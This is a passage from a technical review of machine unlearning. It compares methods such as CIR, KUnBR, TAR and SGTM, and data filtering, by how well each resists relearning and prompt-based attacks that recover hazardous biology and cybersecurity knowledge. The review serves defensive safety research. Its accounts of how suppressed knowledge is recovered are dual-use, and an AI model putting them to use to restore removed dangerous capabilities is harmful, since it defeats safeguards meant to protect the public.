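If removing the cause that an explanation proposes makes relearning recover less knowledge, that supports the explanation. Of the remedies described earlier, the penalty on spurious neurons and the probe-based PARS reduced recovery in some tests, while distillation into random or damaged weights reduced it much more but needed a great deal of computation. Such reductions are stronger evidence when the remedy changes little besides the cause it targets and when a model that never learned the facts takes the same recovery test. A method trained to resist one kind of test may still leave knowledge that other kinds can recover.

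### Keeping shared features out of the update

Sondej and Yang think unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it because it damages shared representations, which, as described earlier, are easily repaired. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters the shared part out of each weight update.

For an MLP weight matrix $W$, the ordinary update is a sum over tokens $t$,

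$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the vector entering the module and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the module's output. If $a_t$ consists mostly of features that are active on all kinds of text, the update changes what the model does with all of them. Sondej and Yang examined this by unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". They wanted the change to carry over to a paraphrase but not to the capital of Spain, and they used the capital of Italy to decide which changes to block. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix instead of single weights cut the unwanted effect from 33% to 5% of the wanted one.

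Each row or column corresponds to one entry of $g_t$ or $a_t$, but a shared feature is usually spread over many entries. CIR therefore removes directions:

1. Run the model over the forget set without changing it, and store $a_t$ and $g_t$ for each trained MLP module.
2. Compute the mean of the stored vectors and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
3. On the next pass, subtract from each vector its component along the mean, then its components along the leading principal components (24 for activations, 36 for gradients).
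4. Build the weight update from what is left.
5. Recompute the mean and the components after every pass, because they drift.

In the ten-weight example, removing the shared feature from the activation vector leaves only the ten fact features. Lowering the logit by 10 then erases the fact by taking each fact weight from 1 to 0. Sondej and Yang got their best results by computing the directions on the forget set itself. This should also remove a topic feature that is active on most forget texts, making a topic gate harder to learn. The filter would not remove a feature for the rower's name, because few forget texts mention her, so erasure could still be incomplete.

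CIR works with any forget loss. Losses on the output, including one that lowers the correct token's logit directly, kept the model from producing the hazardous answers, but it could still pick them from a list. Sondej and Yang therefore chose a loss on the MLP's output vector $M$, compared with the original model's output $M^0$ on the same token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\max(0,\; M \cdot M^0)}{\text{average of } \lVert M^0 \rVert^2}$$

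MLP breaking lowers the dot product between a model's old and new activations. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, lowers their cosine similarity, which the model can also achieve by adding a large vector in a random direction. Adding such a vector hardly affects the dot product, so MLP breaking doesn't reward it.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reportedly lowered accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best baseline, on hazardous biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, while raising loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.1%. These ratios make CIR look more effective than it is, because they are large mainly where the baseline achieved almost nothing. A fall of 40 points, for example, is 80 times a fall of half a point. The claim that CIR does 30 times less damage simply reflects the looser stopping rule for the baselines.

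The recovery test was demanding, with 100 passes of training on 80% of the facts before testing on the rest. With only 20% held out, the biology result rests on about 22 questions. Some of the apparent recovery on cybersecurity may also be guesswork. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of 21 questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of seven other questions.

### CIR in other hands

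Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR on the same model with the same kind of relearning. They were proposing their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), so they had no incentive to make CIR look good. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions before and after relearning, and the loss on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the original model's.

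| Method | Biology | Wikipedia loss | Cybersecurity | Wikipedia loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 1.000 | 57.6% | 1.000 |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 1.300 | 28.7% → 54.6% | 1.207 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% → 47.6% | 1.010 | 28.0% → 50.5% | 1.006 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 1.364 | 27.3% → 55.8% | 1.132 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 1.001 | 20.2% → 37.2% | 1.001 |
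| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 1.001 | 25.9% → 31.6% | 1.001 |

CIR resists relearning well. Combined with MLP breaking, it left biology accuracy 34 points below the original after relearning, compared with 14 points for RMU and 5 for MLP breaking alone. That makes the combination two to seven times as effective on biology and seven to eleven times as effective on cybersecurity. These ratios are much smaller than 80 and 30, though the comparison did not include Circuit Breakers.

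The two MLP breaking rows are the best evidence here for the shared-feature explanation. Both use the same loss, and filtering the updates reduced the recovery from almost complete to small. But CIR helped RMU much less, possibly because RMU pulls every forget text towards the same fixed vector, which gives its gradients a large common part that CIR removes.

Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern by the variance of activations. In a linear approximation, unlearning moves the activations along each principal component $k$ roughly in proportion to its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, so most of the change falls on a few dominant components. Relearning text shares these components, and after $T$ steps it has reversed a fraction

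$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

of the change, where $c$ is a constant. If $cT = 0.05$, a component with variance 100 has recovered by 99% and one with variance 1 by only 5%. In their measurements after gradient ascent, the dominant components often recovered by more than 90%.

MCU removes the mean and the leading components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so the loss can fall only through changes in the minor components. To check whether the choice of components matters, Xiao and colleagues also tried removing an equal number of middle components or random directions. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 31.6% with the leading components removed, 36.9% with the middle ones and 37.6% with random directions. This supports the account, but without CIR, adding MCU to plain MLP breaking lowered the relearned biology score only from 58.8%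 to 57.5%.

Neither study applied the same relearning to a model that had never learned the hazardous facts. The final score of 26% on four-option questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this test shows little recovered knowledge, but a different kind of test might still reveal the facts.

### Making each block forget by itself

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* targets the location of the change. Its researchers suppose that unlearning alters a few "cover layers", which hide the knowledge in the other layers and keep the gradient from reaching it. They propose KUnBR, which trains parts of the network separately:

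1. Run gradient difference on the whole model as a warm-up.
2. For each layer $l$, compute its "knowledge density", the average size of the forget-set gradient on its weights, $K_l = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} (-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)) \rVert_1$.
3. Divide the layers into eight blocks and select the six with the highest total density, leaving out the block that contains the last two layers.
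4. Put one selected block from the unlearned model back into the original model, freeze everything else, and run gradient difference again.
5. Return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next.

In the grafted model, the layers around the block are unchanged from the original model, so they don't suppress the fact. If the block still supplies the fact, the model again gives the answer a high probability, and only changing that block can lower the forget loss.

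The table shows accuracy for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The researchers retrained each model on some of the facts and tested it on others, as Deeb and Roger did.

| Facts to forget | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | KUnBR | KUnBR without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 65.6% | 30.5% → 62.4% | 35.6% → 58.4% | 29.2% → 38.8% | 29.9% → 56.6% |
| Years of events | 63.2% | 25.9% → 68.3% | 26.5% → 67.7% | 25.9% → 36.0% | 25.9% → 36.7% |
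| Invented birthdays | 99.3% | 64.9% → 80.2% | 71.3% → 78.3% | 36.9% → 43.9% | 46.4% → 54.1% |
| MMLU subjects | 54.7% | 35.0% → 57.6% | 31.2% → 38.8% | 16.5% → 28.0% | 36.3% → 40.7% |

KUnBR ended with the lowest accuracy on all four sets. On MMLU, its accuracy rose by 11.5 points and NPO's by 7.6, which contradicts the claim that KUnBR's rose least on all four, although most of its rise only brought it back to chance. KUnBR's advantage was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where gradient difference ended slightly lower than KUnBR on the invented birthdays (46.5% compared with 47.1%).

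It is less clear how far this supports the cover-layer explanation. The version "without re-insertion" is the gradient-difference baseline, which gave the retain loss ten times as much weight as KUnBR did, so a weaker retain loss could account for part of the improvement. The result also depends heavily on the number and size of blocks, with relearned scores on the years of events ranging from 15.2% to 50.0%. A test with altered prompts adds almost no evidence, since gradient difference rose from 18.18% to 21.21% while KUnBR stayed at 18.18%, a gap consistent with one question out of 33.

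The earlier experiment with the last two layers tests more directly where the knowledge is stored. By the method's density measure, these layers' large gradients should mean that they hold much of it, but training them alone gave poor unlearning, though the researchers report no figures. They suspected that the gradients were large because these layers produce the output. In a related comparison, re-inserting only the blocks nearest the output hardly lowered forget accuracy. The restoration experiments suggested that the final layers may help hide a fact, but changing them alone was not enough even to hide it here. The result also weakens the density measure, because a layer can evidently have a large gradient without storing the fact.

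KUnBR may also suppress the knowledge in several places instead of erasing it. Training could add a small cancelling change inside each block, and relearning the facts would then require undoing six such changes instead of one. For the invented birthdays, activation patching against a retrained reference model could distinguish such suppression from erasure.

### Collapsing the forget features to a point

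Unlearning might leave the internal features of the forget data intact and change only how the last layer reads them. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, tested this in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two sets of small photographs. After unlearning, they fitted a linear map from the unlearned model's final features back to the original model's, using a small set of images that contained no forget data. When they applied the map to the forgotten images, accuracy returned to within 5–15% of the original model's across 14 unlearning methods.

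A high score on this test suggests suppression only if a retrained model scores lower. In a similar test by Jang and colleagues, the retrained model recovered too.

One-Point Contraction (OPC) makes the features of all forget images the same. While ordinary training continues on the retain set, an extra term pushes each forget image's feature vector towards zero. In practice it penalizes the length of the vector of logits $z$:

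$$\mathcal{L}_{OPC} = \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_F\, \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

When the logits are all close to zero, the classifier gives every class almost the same probability. If the logit vector has length at most $r$, no two logits differ by more than $\sqrt{2}\,r$, and with $C$ classes no probability can exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{2}\,r}}$$

With ten classes and $r = 0.1$, that limit is 0.114, barely above one in ten. The features of the forgotten images then have no usable differences, so a linear map can't recover anything from them.

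Jung and colleagues report that OPC was the only method in their benchmark to withstand the linear map, and that it also resisted relearning. The first result follows almost directly from the objective, which collapses the same features that the map takes as input, so it provides little evidence about earlier layers. A network could still act as a gate, recognizing the forgotten images early on, keeping everything it had learned about them, and setting the final features to zero.

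OPC also departs from the retraining standard on purpose. A classifier that was never trained on a particular photograph of an aeroplane still extracts features from it and often classifies it correctly, but OPC makes the network process the photograph as if it were unlike anything it was trained on. In a language model, zero logits would give every token equal probability, as with MaxEnt, so the answer would be gibberish, whereas a model that had never been trained on text about the rower would still reply in English.

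### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea that unlearning fails because it leaves the model too close to where it started. In their image classifiers, forgotten photographs came back less fully after relearning when the weights had moved further from the original, so they built methods to increase the distance:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set.
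- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding Euclidean distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, on both forget and retain images, while keeping the current model accurate on the retain set.

The first two have no forget loss. They disturb the whole network and repair only what the retain set needs, much as UNDO does with language models. Both resisted relearning far better than the existing methods, even when the relearning data included up to 100 forgotten images. CBFT was less resistant. It created the intended barrier, with poor accuracy on the straight line between the two sets of weights, but it moved the weights only a short distance. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did.

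Unlike the language-model studies, each comparison here includes a control, a classifier retrained without the forgotten images. The evidence supports the explanation that small weight changes leave knowledge in place. But how far the weights move can't matter in itself, because in the ten-weight example, weights on features that the forget text never activates could move a long way while the fact weights stayed at 1. Random noise works better because it also changes the weights that store the fact, and training on retain text creates no pressure to restore them.

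The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest test accuracy. Repair was possible because the retain set contained 49,500 images, nearly all of the original training data. The equivalent for a language model would be most of the pretraining corpus, and UNDO's losses on Gemma suggest how much capability a model can lose when it is repaired with less data.

### Training against relearning

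Other methods make resistance to relearning part of the objective. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) starts from a model that has already unlearned. It simulates relearning on a copy, measures how confidently the relearned copy predicts the forget text, and changes the starting weights so that future copies will be less confident. Write $A(\theta)$ for the weights after simulated relearning and $H$ for the entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions. The objective is roughly

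$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_F\big[H(\pi_{A(\theta)})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert a(\theta) - a(\theta_u)\rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the activations $a$ close to those of the initial unlearned model $\theta_u$. Differentiating through the whole simulated run would be very expensive, so TAR uses an approximation that treats the gradient at the relearned weights as if it applied to the starting weights.

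Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a cheaper way to pursue a similar goal. It assumes that ordinary unlearning ends in a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply and so undoes the forgetting. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \rho}\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

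At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Shankar and colleagues cite results in which NPO with SAM was as robust as TAR with a small fraction of the compute.

Independent measurements are less encouraging. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained many unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to relearn hazardous biology, using learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 30. The table shows results at the lowest rate and at one five times higher.

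| Method | Before relearning | Lowest rate | Five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 62.5% after 40 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 61.3% after 66 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 60.5% after 73 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 60.9% after 126 steps |

TAR did resist relearning at the lowest rate, but at the higher one it only doubled the number of steps compared with NPO. SAM did less than TAR and made little difference at either rate. Xiao and colleagues also found SAM's benefits inconsistent, and in the comparison with PARS, SAM had left relearning on MUSE almost unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers after three other unlearning methods and found that it did not make any of them more resistant.

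Rosati and colleagues also object to flat minima on theoretical grounds. A flatter loss lets training use a higher learning rate without becoming unstable, so a model that resists relearning at a low learning rate may relearn just as fast at a higher one. They acknowledge that a more selective kind of flattening might help.

ILU aims for invariance to later fine-tuning instead of flatness. In the Llama-3 experiments described earlier, it reduced the recovery of knowledge after training on school mathematics for both NPO and RMU, but much of that recovery remained.

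### Slow relearning without forgetting

A model can resist relearning even if it has forgotten nothing. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with their method SpecDef, which enlarges the strongest directions of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers that shrink the result by the same factor. The model's outputs don't change, but the loss becomes so steeply curved that training is stable only with tiny steps, which makes it very slow. They also prove that someone who knows about such a change can restore fast training, and that the work this takes grows linearly with model size.

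SpecDef slows all later training. Slow relearning of biology would therefore be better evidence of erasure if the model still learned an unrelated subject at normal speed. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) includes such a check. It adds a stage called update-matched unlearning after RMU, and reports that the forgotten knowledge recovered less while the model became better at learning to classify news articles. On TOFU, the extra stage also reduced recovery after gradient difference, NPO, RMU and another method. These are the first results, from the method's own paper, but a general resistance to training is unlikely to explain them.

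### The August 2026 stress tests

Another way around the problem is to leave the weights alone. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, first released in August 2026, tried to recover hazardous knowledge through prompts only. They also wrote 100 safe questions each for biology and cybersecurity, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. None of the remedies above was among the methods they tested, but their results show what such a remedy would have to withstand. For biology on Llama-3-8B:

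| Method | Asked directly | Most successful altered prompts | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM (lowers tokens that an expert would favour) | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

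With NPO, altered prompts recovered 62% of the lost accuracy. A prompt used across more than a thousand questions can't contain their answers, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. RMU's apparent robustness could come from general damage to the model's biology knowledge, since the model also scored at chance on the safe questions. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy by 51 points on the safe questions but by only about one point on MMLU.

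That last result also bears on CIR. Sondej and Yang measured damage mainly by the loss on Wikipedia text, and Xiao and colleagues added MMLU. Both measures could miss damage to harmless biology knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous facts. CIR uses general biology text as its retain set, which should help preserve that knowledge, but it needs to be tested on harmless questions closely related to the hazardous facts.

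OrthoGrad is the method in the table most similar to CIR. It removes from each forget update the part that lies along the gradients of a small retain set, yet it had the largest recovery. Sondej and Yang had argued that filtering whole weight updates lets too much damage through, because the retain examples never match that damage exactly. OrthoGrad's failure is consistent with their argument. It means that trying to protect shared features is not enough, and that how a method finds those features seems to matter.

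### Which explanations gain support

The explanation based on damage to shared features has gained the most support. CIR changed the outcome with the loss held fixed, a second group reproduced the effect, and removing the leading components worked better than removing others. The explanation that training makes too small a change has also gained support, mainly from image classifiers and from UNDO. However, CIR suggests that a small change to the right weights can do more than a large indiscriminate one.

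Plain MLP breaking, like RMU, acts on internal activations, yet models unlearned with it still relearned most of what they had lost. This is further evidence that the output loss is only part of the problem. An internal loss seems to help when something also prevents training from lowering it by changing shared features.

Block re-insertion gives some support to the idea that a few layers hide knowledge that remains in the others, but the experiment used unequal retain weights, so the cause is uncertain. The evidence that sharp minima explain the problem is weak, since SAM was supposed to fix them but hardly slowed relearning. OPC shows that final features can be made useless for recovery, which is compatible with a gate earlier in the network.

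None of these studies varied the retain set while holding the rest fixed, so they don't show whether the retain loss causes topic gates. The effect of forget-set coverage is also largely untested. Sondej and Yang generated 20 sentences for each hazardous fact and found that using more than three made unlearning worse, the opposite of what a simple coverage explanation would predict. They suspect that the later sentences were of lower quality, so a fair test would need many high-quality sentences for each fact.

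## Is suppression inherent to editing a model after training?

All the methods described so far start from a model that has already learned the unwanted knowledge, which may be why they tend to suppress it instead of erasing it. The strong claim is that no gradient-based edit of a trained model can erase knowledge without unacceptable damage to the model's other abilities. The weak claim is only that today's output-based losses don't erase it.

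The strong claim, that editing a trained model can only suppress knowledge, could be true only if it is limited to methods that use an acceptable amount of compute. With enough compute, a developer could always replace every weight with noise and train again on the retained data, and UNDO goes part of the way there.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) comes closest to the strong claim. It says that a capability is "extremely hard" to remove once a base model has it, because models are not organized in a way that lets anyone cut it out cleanly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that post-training techniques typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge deeply. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) defends the weak claim more formally and criticizes only methods that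 use gradient ascent.

Whether the result is acceptable also depends on which model it is compared with. Under the retraining standard that Yoon and colleagues defend, the model should lose any useful ability it owes to the forget data, but a developer who compares it with the original model will see that loss only as damage.

### Knowledge shares structure with other knowledge

Weights that help store a dangerous fact often help with harmless text too, like the "John" neuron described earlier. Researchers call this entanglement. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a limit from it for diffusion models, which generate images. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much of the unwanted concept survives, $\gamma$ the error on neighbouring concepts, $\kappa$ the degree of entanglement, and $L$ a positive constant. Then

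$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa/L$ is 0.1, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon = 0$) causes an error of at least 0.1 on the neighbours. The result rules out perfect erasure with no damage, but not erasure with little damage, because the minimum error shrinks with $\kappa$.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests how much entanglement matters in language models. The researchers trained six models, with 254 million weights each, on the same English Wikipedia text. They used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. This method, explained below, directs what a model learns about biology into a small part of the network. Three measures of the final layer's activations confirmed that biology was more separate from other subjects in models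 trained with SGTM for longer.

They then unlearned biology from all six models and compared the damage at the point where each model's loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which lowers the average probability per token by about a third. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With a method that rewards distance from the original weights, it rose only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

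This supports the entanglement argument, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Most obviously, SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could by itself make it easier to remove. The researchers also measured only losses, so the biology loss might have risen more easily just because the knowledge was easier to suppress.

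Training can reduce entanglement even in a finished model, which is the best reply to the entanglement argument. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to the unlearning loss that pushes the model's internal features for forget text away from those for retain text. Used with SimNPO on MUSE's news articles, the term cut a measure of entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1. It also made relearning harder. Separating the features first, with no forget loss, made later unlearning more effective. CIR instead keeps shared directions out of the update.

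Entanglement also doesn't affect every method in the same way. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compares how closely a fact is connected to the rest of a model's knowledge with what the model still produces after unlearning. The correlations under the method Who's Harry Potter changed sign under gradient ascent with a KL penalty. If entanglement were a uniform barrier to forgetting, the correlations should have had the same sign under both methods.

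### Forget and retain data depend on each other

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that gradient ascent treats the forget and retain sets as if someone could adjust performance on each separately, when the two are statistically related. The clearest case is a forget set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without it has never seen those examples, so for that model they are simply another test set. Its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on new data:

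$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_F| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2\,e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

If the retrained classifier recognizes 90% of new photographs, it should also recognize about 90% of the forgotten ones. With 1,000 forgotten photographs, the chance that the two rates differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on the forgotten photographs, which makes the edited model less like the retrained model it is supposed to match.

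The lemma has a different consequence for isolated facts. A model that never read about the rower would be close to guessing her home town, as it would be for any other athlete it had never read about. Lowering the probability of "Trieste" therefore moves the model towards the retrained reference, at least until the probability falls to the reference's level.

A second result concerns a forget set that shares a feature with the retain set. The setting is logistic regression with an exponential loss and a penalty of strength $\mu$ on large weights. In the simplest version, each example uses one feature, and all the examples that use it favour a positive weight $w$. Suppose $r$ of the retained examples $R$ and $f$ of the forget examples $F$ use the feature, and $D$ is the full dataset. For retraining, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives $\mu w = \frac{r}{|R|}e^{-w}$. The solution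 uses the Lambert function $W$, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$, and the same step gives the other two weights:

$$w_{\text{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{r+f}{\mu|D|}\right), \quad w_{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{r}{\mu|R|}\right), \quad w_{\text{GD}} = W\!\left(\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{r}{|R|}-\frac{f}{|F|}\right)\right)$$

The last is the weight that gradient difference aims for. It depends on the share of retained examples that use the feature minus the share of forget examples that do. If the shares are equal, gradient difference takes the weight to zero, while retraining leaves it exactly where it was. With 900 retained examples, 100 to forget and $\mu = 0.01$:

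| Examples using the feature (retained, forget) | Original weight | Retrained weight | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 90, 10 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 10, 50 | 1.43 | 0.61 | falls without limit |

In the first two rows, every step of gradient difference moves the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early only limits the harm. In the third row, the feature is much more common in the forget set, and gradient difference moves the weight in the right direction. The weight passes 0.61 on the way down, so stopping at the right time would work. Features specific to an unwanted fact belong in the third row, and shared features in the first two. The theorem therefore explains well why ascent damages shared features, but it doesn't show that features specific to the fact must survive.

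Further training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. In another example, a classifier with two weights has to forget two of four identical points. The reversed gradients of those two points cancel the gradients of the two it should keep, which has the same effect as removing all four. The classifier settles on a boundary that gets 10 of the 12 retained points right, compared with 11 for retraining, and ordinary training can't move it from there.

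The experiments used image classifiers, mainly ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For most forget sets, gradient ascent either broke the model or hardly changed it, whether or not it alternated with training on retained images. A few runs did better. On one forget set, ascent combined with retain training moved closer to the retrained models without breaking the classifier, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

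Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exclude from their argument methods that don't try to worsen performance on the forget set, such as those based on influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected the model. They also suggest methods based on noise or on returning to an earlier stage of training as possible alternatives. Their argument therefore leaves open whether suppression is inherent to all editing after training.

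*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can't bring two linear models to the same retrained model if they learned the same data in different orders and ended with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the same forget set multiplies some of those differences at every step. A difference that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. But both models could lose a fact and still have different weights, so the theorem limits matching a retrained model more than it limits erasure.

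### No forget set lists everything

The third argument is that developers can't write down everything a model should lose. Incomplete forget sets explained some unlearning failures on song lyrics and family relationships. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, so no single text contains the knowledge that needs to be removed.

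A retrained model could do that too, so this limits any method of removing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (2024) made a related argument about models that learn well from their prompts, since a user can put the missing information in the prompt. A method also doesn't always need a full list, since UNDO worked with very few labels, although only on broad subjects.

The dependence between forget and retain data is the weakest of the three premises as support for the strong claim. It is often slight for isolated facts, and the theorems built on it concern gradient ascent. Entanglement gives the best argument, but it also assumes that later training can't separate the knowledge with reasonable effort, and early results on reducing entanglement are evidence against that assumption.

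### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid the difficulty by never letting the knowledge spread through the network, most simply by leaving the relevant texts out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues checked every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. One version of their filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and could let them through. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

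"Deep Ignorance" tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Filtering held up more than ten times as long as the post-hoc baselines, which were Circuit Breakers with and without an additional form of adversarial training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

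Before any further training, Circuit Breakers did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models also still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that they tested only one kind of knowledge, in text-only models without instruction training. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts.

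Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One version lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing the tokens left medical performance at the level an unfiltered model reaches with 1/7,000 of the compute.

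They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Models trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many tokens as models unlearned with RMU, while those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. How much more robust filtering is than unlearning therefore depends largely on how completely it removes the subject.

### Keeping knowledge in one place

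Filtering fails to the extent that its labels are wrong, since the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed SGTM for this problem. They keep all the text but reserve part of the network for the unwanted subject, in their main experiment one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

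1. On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
2. On a tenth of the other text, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On everything else, all the weights learn as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Biology text with the wrong label falls into the last two groups, mostly the third, and could add biology knowledge throughout the network. But once the reserved weights specialize in biology, they are strongly active on such text and receive most of the update. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less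 than 1% as many.

Shilov and colleagues ran their biology experiments on models with 254 million weights. The model treated with RMU regained the original loss on biology after retraining on 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed 92 million, and two models pretrained on filtered data needed 85 and 92 million. The original pretraining data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount and the RMU model about a tenth.

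SGTM needed roughly 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept because they used small models and measured only prediction loss. They expect SGTM, like filtering, to be weak when a prompt supplies the information.

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the idea to several subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small MLP module for each subject to every layer, beside the main MLP. With $h$ as the input and $E_i$ as the modules, the layer computes

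$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an active module and 0 for one that is switched off. The main MLP is always active. On virology text, the virology module is active too and always learns. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen on such text, but in the paper's main experiment they still learned from half of the batches. A developer can later delete the virology module, or keep it for a trusted laboratory.

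Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language about as well as filtering did. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM did much better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Lower scores are better here, and 1 matches a model trained on everything. They then trained each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, but this training undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, the baseline method they applied after training.

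| Method | Weights | Relearning text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | up to 300 million tokens | over ten times as resistant as Circuit Breakers |
| Token removal (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | until equal to the unfiltered model | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens to recover | 7 times as many tokens as RMU |
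| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 800 million in the comparison with MaxEnt | about 0.5 million tokens | close to filtering, far above MaxEnt |

The GRAM test used about 1/600 as much text as the largest test of filtering, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with more text. They also don't know how the later stages of training a chatbot would affect the modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate.

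### Separable knowledge can be removed

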